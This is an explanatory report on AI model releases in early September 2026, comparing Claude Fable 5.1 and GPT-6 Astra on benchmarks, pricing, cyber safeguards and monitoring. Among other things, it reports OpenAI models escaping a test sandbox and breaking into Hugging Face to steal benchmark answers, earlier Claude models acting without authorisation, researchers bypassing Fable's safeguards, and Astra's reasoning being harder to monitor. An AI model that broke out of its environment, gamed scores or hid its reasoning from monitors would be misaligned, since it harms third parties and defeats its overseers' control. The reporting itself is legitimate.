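# Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's missing flagship: the AI releases of early September 2026

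## The companies, the models and the events that led up to the week

Anthropic began selling its new top AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, on Tuesday 1 September 2026. OpenAI released its own new top model, GPT-6 Astra, on Thursday 3 September, at first only to a limited set of organisations. Google and Meta also released models that week, but Google's was a small one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its promised flagship was months late. All of these are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or instructions for other software. Companies increasingly use them as agents, which work through long tasks step by step with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

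### Who was selling what in August

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its most expensive widely available model in August was Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 was cheaper and did better on many tests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had GPT-5.6 Sol. Google divides its Gemini models into a flagship line, Pro, and a small, cheap line, Flash. In August it offered Flash models while customers waited for the next Pro. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had Muse Spark.

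A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. No fixed test defines the label, and a model can lose it within months.

Companies charge for these models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A customer who sent it 100,000 tokens of contracts (roughly a 250-page book) and got back a 2,000-token summary would pay $1 for the input and 10 cents for the output. Agents send the model the same instructions, documents and record of earlier work at every step, so the companies store that text and charge a lower rate, the cache-read price, each time it is reused. For Fable 5 that rate was $1 per million tokens, according to TechSpot,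 a technology news site.

### Benchmarks and harnesses

Most claims about which model is best rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which Anthropic featured in its September launch, has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research. The model gets a written instruction and a command line, and hidden tests grade the files it produces. The small number of tasks makes the scores imprecise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model, Anthropic puts the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

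A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls its tools, its context and its memory between requests. Earlier Claude models, for example, struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness gave them extra tools, while Anthropic reported that Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Claude scores come from Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and the GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from OpenAI's, Codex, so the comparison is between two products, each combining a model and a harness.

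Another setting, effort, controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers. Most of Anthropic's headline scores were measured at maximum effort, but Fable 5.1 defaults to medium on Claude.ai, the company's chat site.

### June: Fable 5 and the export controls

In April, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to a group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, under the name Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor to everyone as Claude Fable 5, and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the public model came less than three months after the restricted one.

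Fable differed from Mythos in having a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitored each exchange. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to catch some harmless requests too. It said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

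Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

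The public account of the reason for the order comes mainly from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specifics. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, some from other companies, and found they could do the same. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

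The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). So by midsummer both companies knew that the government might intervene in a launch. Anthropic also had customers who were annoyed by its safeguards, and much of what it announced in September was a response to them.

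### July: the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's trouble came a month later, in mid-July, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the agent had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

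On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To measure the most they could do, it ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters that customers' versions have. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside it and got out. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to take them. OpenAI believes the models were fixated on getting a good score.

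OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was not involved in the breach. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI said that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, the highest cybersecurity rating in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards each rating requires. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to test it further.

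That summer Anthropic also disclosed that earlier Claude models, under unusually permissive test conditions, had acted without authorisation against real systems, and it paused its external cybersecurity evaluations for a time, TechSpot reported. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing these disclosures.

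### The week, day by day

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the date on Anthropic's system card. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) the same day and its *Safety overview* (2026) of the released model on 3 September. The dates for Google and Meta are less exact. Axios mentioned in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* on 3 September that both had announced updates that week. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, produced the first independent scores for Astra. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted them on his blog the day Astra came out.

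| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations |
| 1 September | OpenAI gives notice that Astra is coming and that it meets the Critical threshold |
| By 3 September | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| By 3 September | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity defenders |
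| 3 September | Artificial Analysis publishes its first scores: Astra gets 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1 |
| In the days after 3 September | OpenAI extends Astra in phases to paying ChatGPT users and to developers |

### What Anthropic released, and what it claimed

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeat the June arrangement. They have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and differ only in their safeguards. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists in an access programme it runs with the US government, and said a parallel programme for cybersecurity work would include Mythos "in the near future".

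Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 give an idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Mythos 5.1 got 60.9% and Fable 5.1 got 55.8%, each with a standard error of about two points. Fable scored lower because an older model takes over whenever the safeguard classifiers are triggered.

In its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic called the pair "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". It backed the claim with seven benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 led on all of them.

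| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 52.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% | 22.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 55.8% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 37.3% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (knowledge work; a rating, not a percentage) | 1853 | 1723 | 1824 | 1711 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 17.1% | 26.9% | 19.6% |
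| CursorBench 3.2.0 (coding) | 73.4% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 67.2% |

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 overstates the new model's progress, because Opus 5 had already passed Fable 5 on four of these five tests. It did so partly because Fable 5 scored zero on AutomationBench tasks where its safeguards intervened. Most of Fable 5.1's gains over Opus 5 are modest, but its lead of almost 24 points on the science benchmark is far too large to be noise.

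Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but two of the better pieces of evidence come from outside the company. Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured the CursorBench scores. Proximal, which builds very long engineering tasks, ran every model in its own harness on the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, ahead of Opus 5 at 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.32.

The system card also has results that the announcement's table leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable 5.1 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% to 90.0%, and Opus 5 beat it on software problems that include screenshots, 59.4% to 54.7%. On FrontierCode, which marks down any change outside the assigned task, Fable 5.1 did worse at high effort because it added small edits that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's announcement describes Mythos 5.1 as better aligned than Mythos 5 on most measures, but the system card adds that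 it is slightly less aligned than Opus 5 and less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

Anthropic also claimed scientific results for its models. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. Fable 5.1 produced a sharper elevation map of a third of Venus from radar images more than 30 years old.

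The rest of the launch dealt with complaints:

- **Price.** Anthropic kept the main token prices and cut the cache-read price by 75%, which it expected to take about a quarter off a typical bill.
- **Data retention.** In June it had begun to require that it keep business customers' data for 30 days, to catch misuse. It now promised a system, due to start in the autumn, in which customers hold that data themselves.
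- **Safeguards.** It said the classifiers would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often over cybersecurity, and would fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them.

Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interruptions from its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Even after the changes, Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

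The same article quotes Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, who thought that "releasing Fable 5.1 before Astra is quite a flex". Releasing first also helped Anthropic in its comparison table, where the only rival was GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released a more capable model two days later.

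## How OpenAI released Astra in stages

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August. It held Astra back, gave vetted security workers an older model with fewer restrictions, and then released Astra to some organisations a day before everyone else. Subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan could use Astra four weeks after the warning.

### The August delay

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity. It had concluded only the night before that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating. It stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and promised to test the model with government agencies and some AI safety organisations.

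News reports gave different reasons for the delay that followed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) attributed it to the Hugging Face breach, while Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* attributed it to Astra's capabilities. Both contributed. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI then set stricter rules for anything involving Astra because the model might be rated Critical, and many training and testing jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to more isolated systems.

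OpenAI's largest planned training run stopped for longer and restarted on 28 August. This probably did not delay the September release, because OpenAI said the larger runs it held back were to train future versions of Astra.

OpenAI never published an original release date for Astra, so it's hard to say how late the model was. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said only that the release took longer than he had hoped (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI was using the model internally weeks before launch, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page for businesses.

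Under the new monitoring, automated detectors check the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough ones, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In August OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

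### GPT-5.6-Cyber and the two levels of Daybreak

Defenders and attackers often ask AI models for the same things. A security team that finds a flaw may want to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to check how serious it is. A model that refuses every such request blocks defenders as well as attackers, and Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

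OpenAI's answer came on 10 August, three days after the Astra warning. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it split its Daybreak programme into two levels:

- Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins.
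- Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to do specialised security work and to refuse less of it.

OpenAI tested the models on a set of advanced requests, including ones for exploits and ways around login systems. The ordinary version of Sol complied with 1.5% of them, Sol in Daybreak Blue with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. Blue makes little difference because it removes only the filters around the model, and Sol itself was trained to refuse such requests. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

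OpenAI accepts individuals and organisations into Daybreak after it checks their identity and they attest that their work is authorised. It also monitors what they do, and since 1 September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys. Axios reported that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could build the models into their products and services, so the programme reaches beyond specialist security teams.

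OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, one level below Critical, so it could offer the smaller model while it held Astra back. Even so, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges, and a serious flaw in Chrome that Google then fixed. The company argued that attackers would soon have similar tools, and that defenders should get them first.

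### What the Critical rating means

On 1 September OpenAI stopped saying that Astra might be Critical and said that it was. The definition turns on zero-days, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about and so have had no days to fix. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them, in many well-protected and important real systems, without human help.
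2. Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first condition. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. It also came across two zero-days during a separate evaluation, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on two benchmarks of exploit writing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with Sol's 30.3%. OpenAI ran both benchmarks without the safeguards in customers' versions.

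Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical, though Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called this the first time that any model had posed such a risk. OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra met it, and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. Anthropic rates its models under a different policy, so the lack of a Critical label on Mythos 5.1 is not evidence that it is less dangerous than Astra.

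### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI worried that a customer would use Astra for an attack, and that Astra would attack something on its own, as earlier models had done at Hugging Face.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more firmly. In a test using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still answered about one in twelve, so OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model and trained Astra to apply stricter rules to accounts the company considers high-risk.

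OpenAI addressed the second danger by training Astra to stay within its assigned task. It then built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking exercise, and the model can try to cheat by breaking into the systems around it. Sol tried this in about half of the runs (OpenAI gave 56% on 1 September and 48% two days later) and Astra in none. That's a big improvement on the failure that had embarrassed the company, but a model can pass a test like this and still misbehave elsewhere. OpenAI made the same point on 9 September, when it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

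The last layer is the same kind of monitoring that OpenAI uses internally. Whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop it. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and let it continue. Developers whose own software calls the model through the API don't get that option, and the task stops. OpenAI warned that false alarms would interrupt some harmless work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security, and that these interruptions would be more common at launch than it ultimately wanted.

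### Who had Astra on 3 September

OpenAI wrote that Astra was going to "a limited set of organizations" that day and to everyone else over the following days. It did not name the organisations. Axios reported that they belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity-focused programme, and Constantin, citing Bloomberg, described them as business users in Daybreak. Forlini described a slightly wider group in Fortune, a limited set of enterprise customers that included those in Daybreak.

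So Daybreak organisations had access on the first day and ordinary subscribers did not. It is unclear whether companies outside Daybreak had it too. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) counts Canva, which makes design software, among the early users, and OpenAI's launch post quotes the trading firm Jane Street and the legal software maker Harvey on Astra's results in their tests. This fits Fortune's wording better than Axios's, but it isn't proof, because companies that test a model before launch may not keep it afterwards, and any of these firms could have a security team in Daybreak. Fortune's version is safer to repeat.

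Organisations in Daybreak got the model sooner, but they got little more help with hacking. Defenders could use the launch version to review code for security problems and patch them, but it refused more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for Daybreak members "in the coming weeks" so that they could use Astra to confirm vulnerabilities, analyse malware and build tools that detect attacks. Until then, only a small group of alpha testers would be able to use Astra for advanced security work.

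Daybreak members could analyse malware with Sol, and those with Red access could write exploits with GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they had to wait to use Astra, the most capable of the three models, for either task. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

### The complaints, and the release to everyone else

Subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro plan were used to getting new models first, but on 3 September corporate customers got Astra before them. *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车*, a report by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described complaints piling up under OpenAI employees' launch posts on X. Within hours Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" and said he hoped people would have Astra by the weekend but could not promise it. "I know it is frustrating and I appreciate the patience," he wrote in a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about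 how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

To compensate paying users, OpenAI also offered to reset their usage limits once for each day they went without Astra. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* noted that OpenAI had still not confirmed a date for wider access.

Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI began giving Astra to Business customers and to subscribers on the $100 and $200 Pro plans on 4 September. Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers got it the same day, but only in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs, and not in the ordinary chat window. By the following week, developers could use it through the API, and Enterprise customers could use it once an administrator had switched it on.

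The Wallstreetcn article treats the episode as part of a pattern. Altman had also admitted to mishandling parts of the GPT-5 launch in 2025, and the article argues that repeated muddles damage customers' trust in OpenAI and give competitors an opening. That may be true over several launches, but this one delayed access for most subscribers by about a day, and OpenAI could have avoided much of the anger by telling them beforehand that companies would get access first.

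If OpenAI staged the release to let defenders prepare before attackers got hold of Astra, one day was far too short. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for roughly two months before the public got a comparable model, long enough to find flaws and fix many of them. The limits that might matter for security are those on what Astra will do, and they stayed in place when subscribers got access.

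The order in which customers got the model seems to have depended at least as much on computing power. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra is "a very large model" and that a limited start would let the company add capacity. That explanation became more believable on 11 September, when Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's systems so much that the company had stopped taking new customers for its most expensive individual plan.

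### Did Anthropic and OpenAI really choose opposite policies?

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would restrict Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5.1 could now look for software vulnerabilities. *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* (roughly, "Fable 5.1 looks for flaws, Astra gets fenced in"; Cornelißen, 2026) argues that it is too simple to see this as one company tightening its rules while the other relaxed them.

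Cornelißen focuses mainly on what Anthropic does with requests that Fable may not handle. If a user asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit for a flaw it has found, Anthropic's safeguards pass the request to one of its Opus models. They do the same with requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission, and with requests to search compiled programs for flaws. So Anthropic has split the work between two models without clearly preventing it. For many website flaws, a good description already provides most of the exploit. For memory errors in well-protected software, writing the exploit is still hard, although Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that it is getting easier.

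This is a fair criticism of "find but don't exploit" as a barrier against misuse, though it may be a little too strong. The Opus models have their own safeguards, which presumably stop some of the requests that reach them. Outsiders can't tell how many, because Anthropic has not published exactly which requests its classifiers flag.

Put side by side, the rules for people without special access are very similar:

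| Model in early September | Who could use it | Finding and fixing flaws | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Everyone | Yes | Passed to an Opus model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some organisations, then paying users | Yes, through code review and patching | Refused |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved members of Daybreak Red | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted US organisations | Yes | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1 |

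The two companies also treat security professionals in broadly similar ways. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had opened a Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security workers use its models for legitimate attack work without the usual cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the programme and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak Red. At the start of September, both companies were still promising defenders wider access to their strongest models.

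A Fable user who asks for an exploit may get an answer from a weaker model, while an Astra user gets a refusal. An Astra agent whose actions trigger the monitoring may also stop halfway through a job. Anthropic's approach is less disruptive for a programmer who triggers the safeguards by accident, but OpenAI's is stricter with someone who triggers them on purpose.

It may also be reasonable to treat the models differently if Astra is better at hacking. OpenAI's launch table has Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, about the same as Sol, which OpenAI rates below Critical. A company could reasonably allow a model at that level to do more than Astra. But the score may understate what the model underneath Fable can do, since Fable's safeguards interfere with this kind of task, and OpenAI's table has no figure for Mythos 5.1. The direction of the changes that week is also a poor guide to which company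 was more cautious, because Anthropic was relaxing its strict rules from June while OpenAI was setting the first rules for a new model.

### The worry about Astra's written reasoning

At launch, OpenAI maintained that Astra is better aligned than Sol and less likely to break security rules, but admitted that its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is harder to monitor for signs of misbehaviour. This especially worried safety advocates after the Hugging Face breach because, according to the Wallstreetcn report, such monitoring had revealed key details of the breach.

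Some coverage overstated the evidence, including The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, whose headline describes Astra as a model that "sometimes tries to evade oversight". OpenAI's findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to do so, so they are much weaker evidence that Astra tries to hide things than of what it could hide if it tried. That ability is still a problem for OpenAI, because its new safeguards are supposed to catch unauthorised actions partly by reading the model's reasoning.

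The day before the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Stack reported his warning alongside the release.

### Who outside OpenAI checked the model

AISI, the British government's AI institute, tested Astra independently, and OpenAI included the results in the system card. Like OpenAI, the institute found that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, The Stack reported. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drew attention to the finding that weekend.

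The European Union had no equivalent check before launch. As Constantin pointed out, the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before releasing it, under a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the Trump administration. Neither side has made the details of the agreement public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government. When Forlini asked what that involved, he declined to explain, saying he did not want to misstate the details. According to Constantin, he also said the government had asked for no changes.

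It's hard to put much weight on that without knowing what the reviewers tested or how long they had. The agreement expressly states that it is not a system of preclearance, so the review gave officials no veto over Astra. They had other ways to act, as the June export controls on Fable 5 had shown.

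## What the two models cost and how much of them a subscriber got

Anthropic and OpenAI charged developers the same headline rates for their new models, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. One bill could still be twice the other, because the companies priced reused text differently and the models needed very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Most individual users paid for a monthly subscription instead, so they cared more about how much use of the model it included.

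### The price lists

| Price per million tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Storing input in the cache | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Cache read | $1 | $0.25 | $1 |
| Output | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Only the cache-read price differs between the models. As Cornelißen pointed out, a developer who doesn't use caching pays the same price per token for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5. On Claude, the storage price in the table covers five minutes of caching. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a one-hour option at $20 per million tokens.

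The gap is wider for very long requests. When a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles Astra's input and cache prices and raises its output price by half. Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1 stay the same up to the model's limit of a million tokens. Re-reading 300,000 stored tokens therefore costs 60 cents with Astra and 7.5 cents with Fable 5.1, and an agent may do this at every step. Under OpenAI's rate card for Enterprise customers at the end of October, people who used Codex through a ChatGPT account did not pay the long-request surcharge or any charge for storing text in the cache.

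### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent finishes a task in about 25 steps. In total, it takes in 160,000 tokens of new text, such as instructions, files and test results, and stores them in the cache. It writes 80,000 tokens of output, including its reasoning, which both companies bill as output. It also reads 2 million tokens from the cache.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Astra, with a third of the output |
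|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 tokens of new text | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 million tokens of cache reads | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Output | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $1.35 |
| **Total** | **$8.00** | **$6.50** | **$8.00** | **$5.35** |

If all three models use the same number of tokens, Fable 5.1 is the cheapest by $1.50, or 19%. But $1.50 buys 30,000 output tokens. Astra is cheaper than Fable 5.1 if it does the job with fewer than 50,000 output tokens.

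The last column is realistic. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 78,000, both at maximum effort. An agent that writes less probably also takes fewer steps and rereads less, which would lower Astra's bill further.

Fable 5.1 can also lose its cost advantage over Fable 5 by writing more tokens. If it writes 110,000 tokens where Fable 5 would have written 80,000, both cost $8.

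### Was Fable 5.1 cheaper than Fable 5?

On launch day, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task in its Intelligence Index, 20% more than Fable 5 at $3.14. Anthropic, by contrast, advertised savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on work that relies heavily on agents. Cheaper cache reads saved about $1.40 per task, but Fable 5.1 wrote roughly 1.7 times as much output as Fable 5.

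*Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to caching. It says that Anthropic's figures hold for work that re-reads a lot of stored text, and that Artificial Analysis' tests barely use any. The claim about the tests can't be right if the cheaper cache reads saved $1.40 per task. Bray's other explanation, effort settings, is more convincing. Anthropic calculated its savings from customer traffic at default effort, while Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort.

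Bray writes for Firecrawl, a company that sells web-search tools to people who build agents, and ran some builds to check. Cheaper cache reads cut the bill for Fable 5.1 by 15 to 30%, less than Anthropic's range because the price of storing text had not changed. Fable 5.1 also wrote about a third more output than Fable 5, so the average build cost $7.00 with Fable 5.1 and $6.88 with Fable 5. That difference is too small to count, given that Bray made only two builds with each model and that the same prompt could produce 45% more output on one run than on another.

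The effort setting can affect cost more than the choice of model. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 for the same drawing at all five effort settings. The drawing cost about 10 cents at low or medium effort, 13 cents at high, $1.83 at extra high and $3.30 at maximum. Claude Code defaults to high and Claude.ai to medium, which means many people paid far less than the published comparisons at maximum effort suggest.

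Many of them could also have used a cheaper model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* advised customers to start with Opus 5 for most work, at half the price per token. Bray's results support this for tightly specified prompts, where Fable 5.1 cost between 1.75 and 2.75 times as much as Opus 5. But on an open-ended brief, Opus 5 kept exploring, re-read six times as much text and cost an average of $11.83.

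### Cost per task in September

Artificial Analysis published the best comparison of Astra with Fable 5.1 on 9 September, using version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index and a separate index for coding agents. All the figures are for maximum effort. The rounded figures are calculated from percentages, because Artificial Analysis did not report those amounts in dollars.

| Cost per task | Intelligence Index v4.3 | Coding Agent Index |
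|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 | $7.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $7.63 | about $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $2 | about $6 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place on both indices, so Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much for the same Intelligence Index score. Its cheaper cache reads didn't come close to offsetting the extra tokens it used. The gap was also large at low effort, where Astra cost $0.82 per task and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* puts Fable 5.1 at $2.37.

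OpenAI says Astra's cost is low because it trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Doing less can also make the work worse. On one test of office work, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1, and was rated lower than Sol.

Sol was still the cheaper OpenAI model. At $4 for input and $20 for output, it cost 40% as much per token as Astra. Astra used fewer tokens, but not few enough to make up the difference. In Artificial Analysis' first test, on 3 September, Astra cost more than Sol for the same score (OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*). On version 4.3, Astra still cost more but scored higher.

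These costs are only comparable within one version. Fable 5.1's cost per task rose from $3.76 on 1 September to $7.63 on 9 September, although its price stayed the same, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tasks and made some of them harder. By the start of November, on version 5.0, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* listed $10.85 per task even at extra high effort, one setting below maximum.

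### What a subscription included

ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro each cost $20 a month. Plus included some use of Astra, but Pro subscribers had to pay extra to use Fable 5.1.

The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that in July Anthropic cut regular limits by a third as a bonus period ended, and moved Pro users to pay-as-you-go credits at API prices after a one-time credit of $100. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Fable 5.1 followed the same rules, without the free credit.

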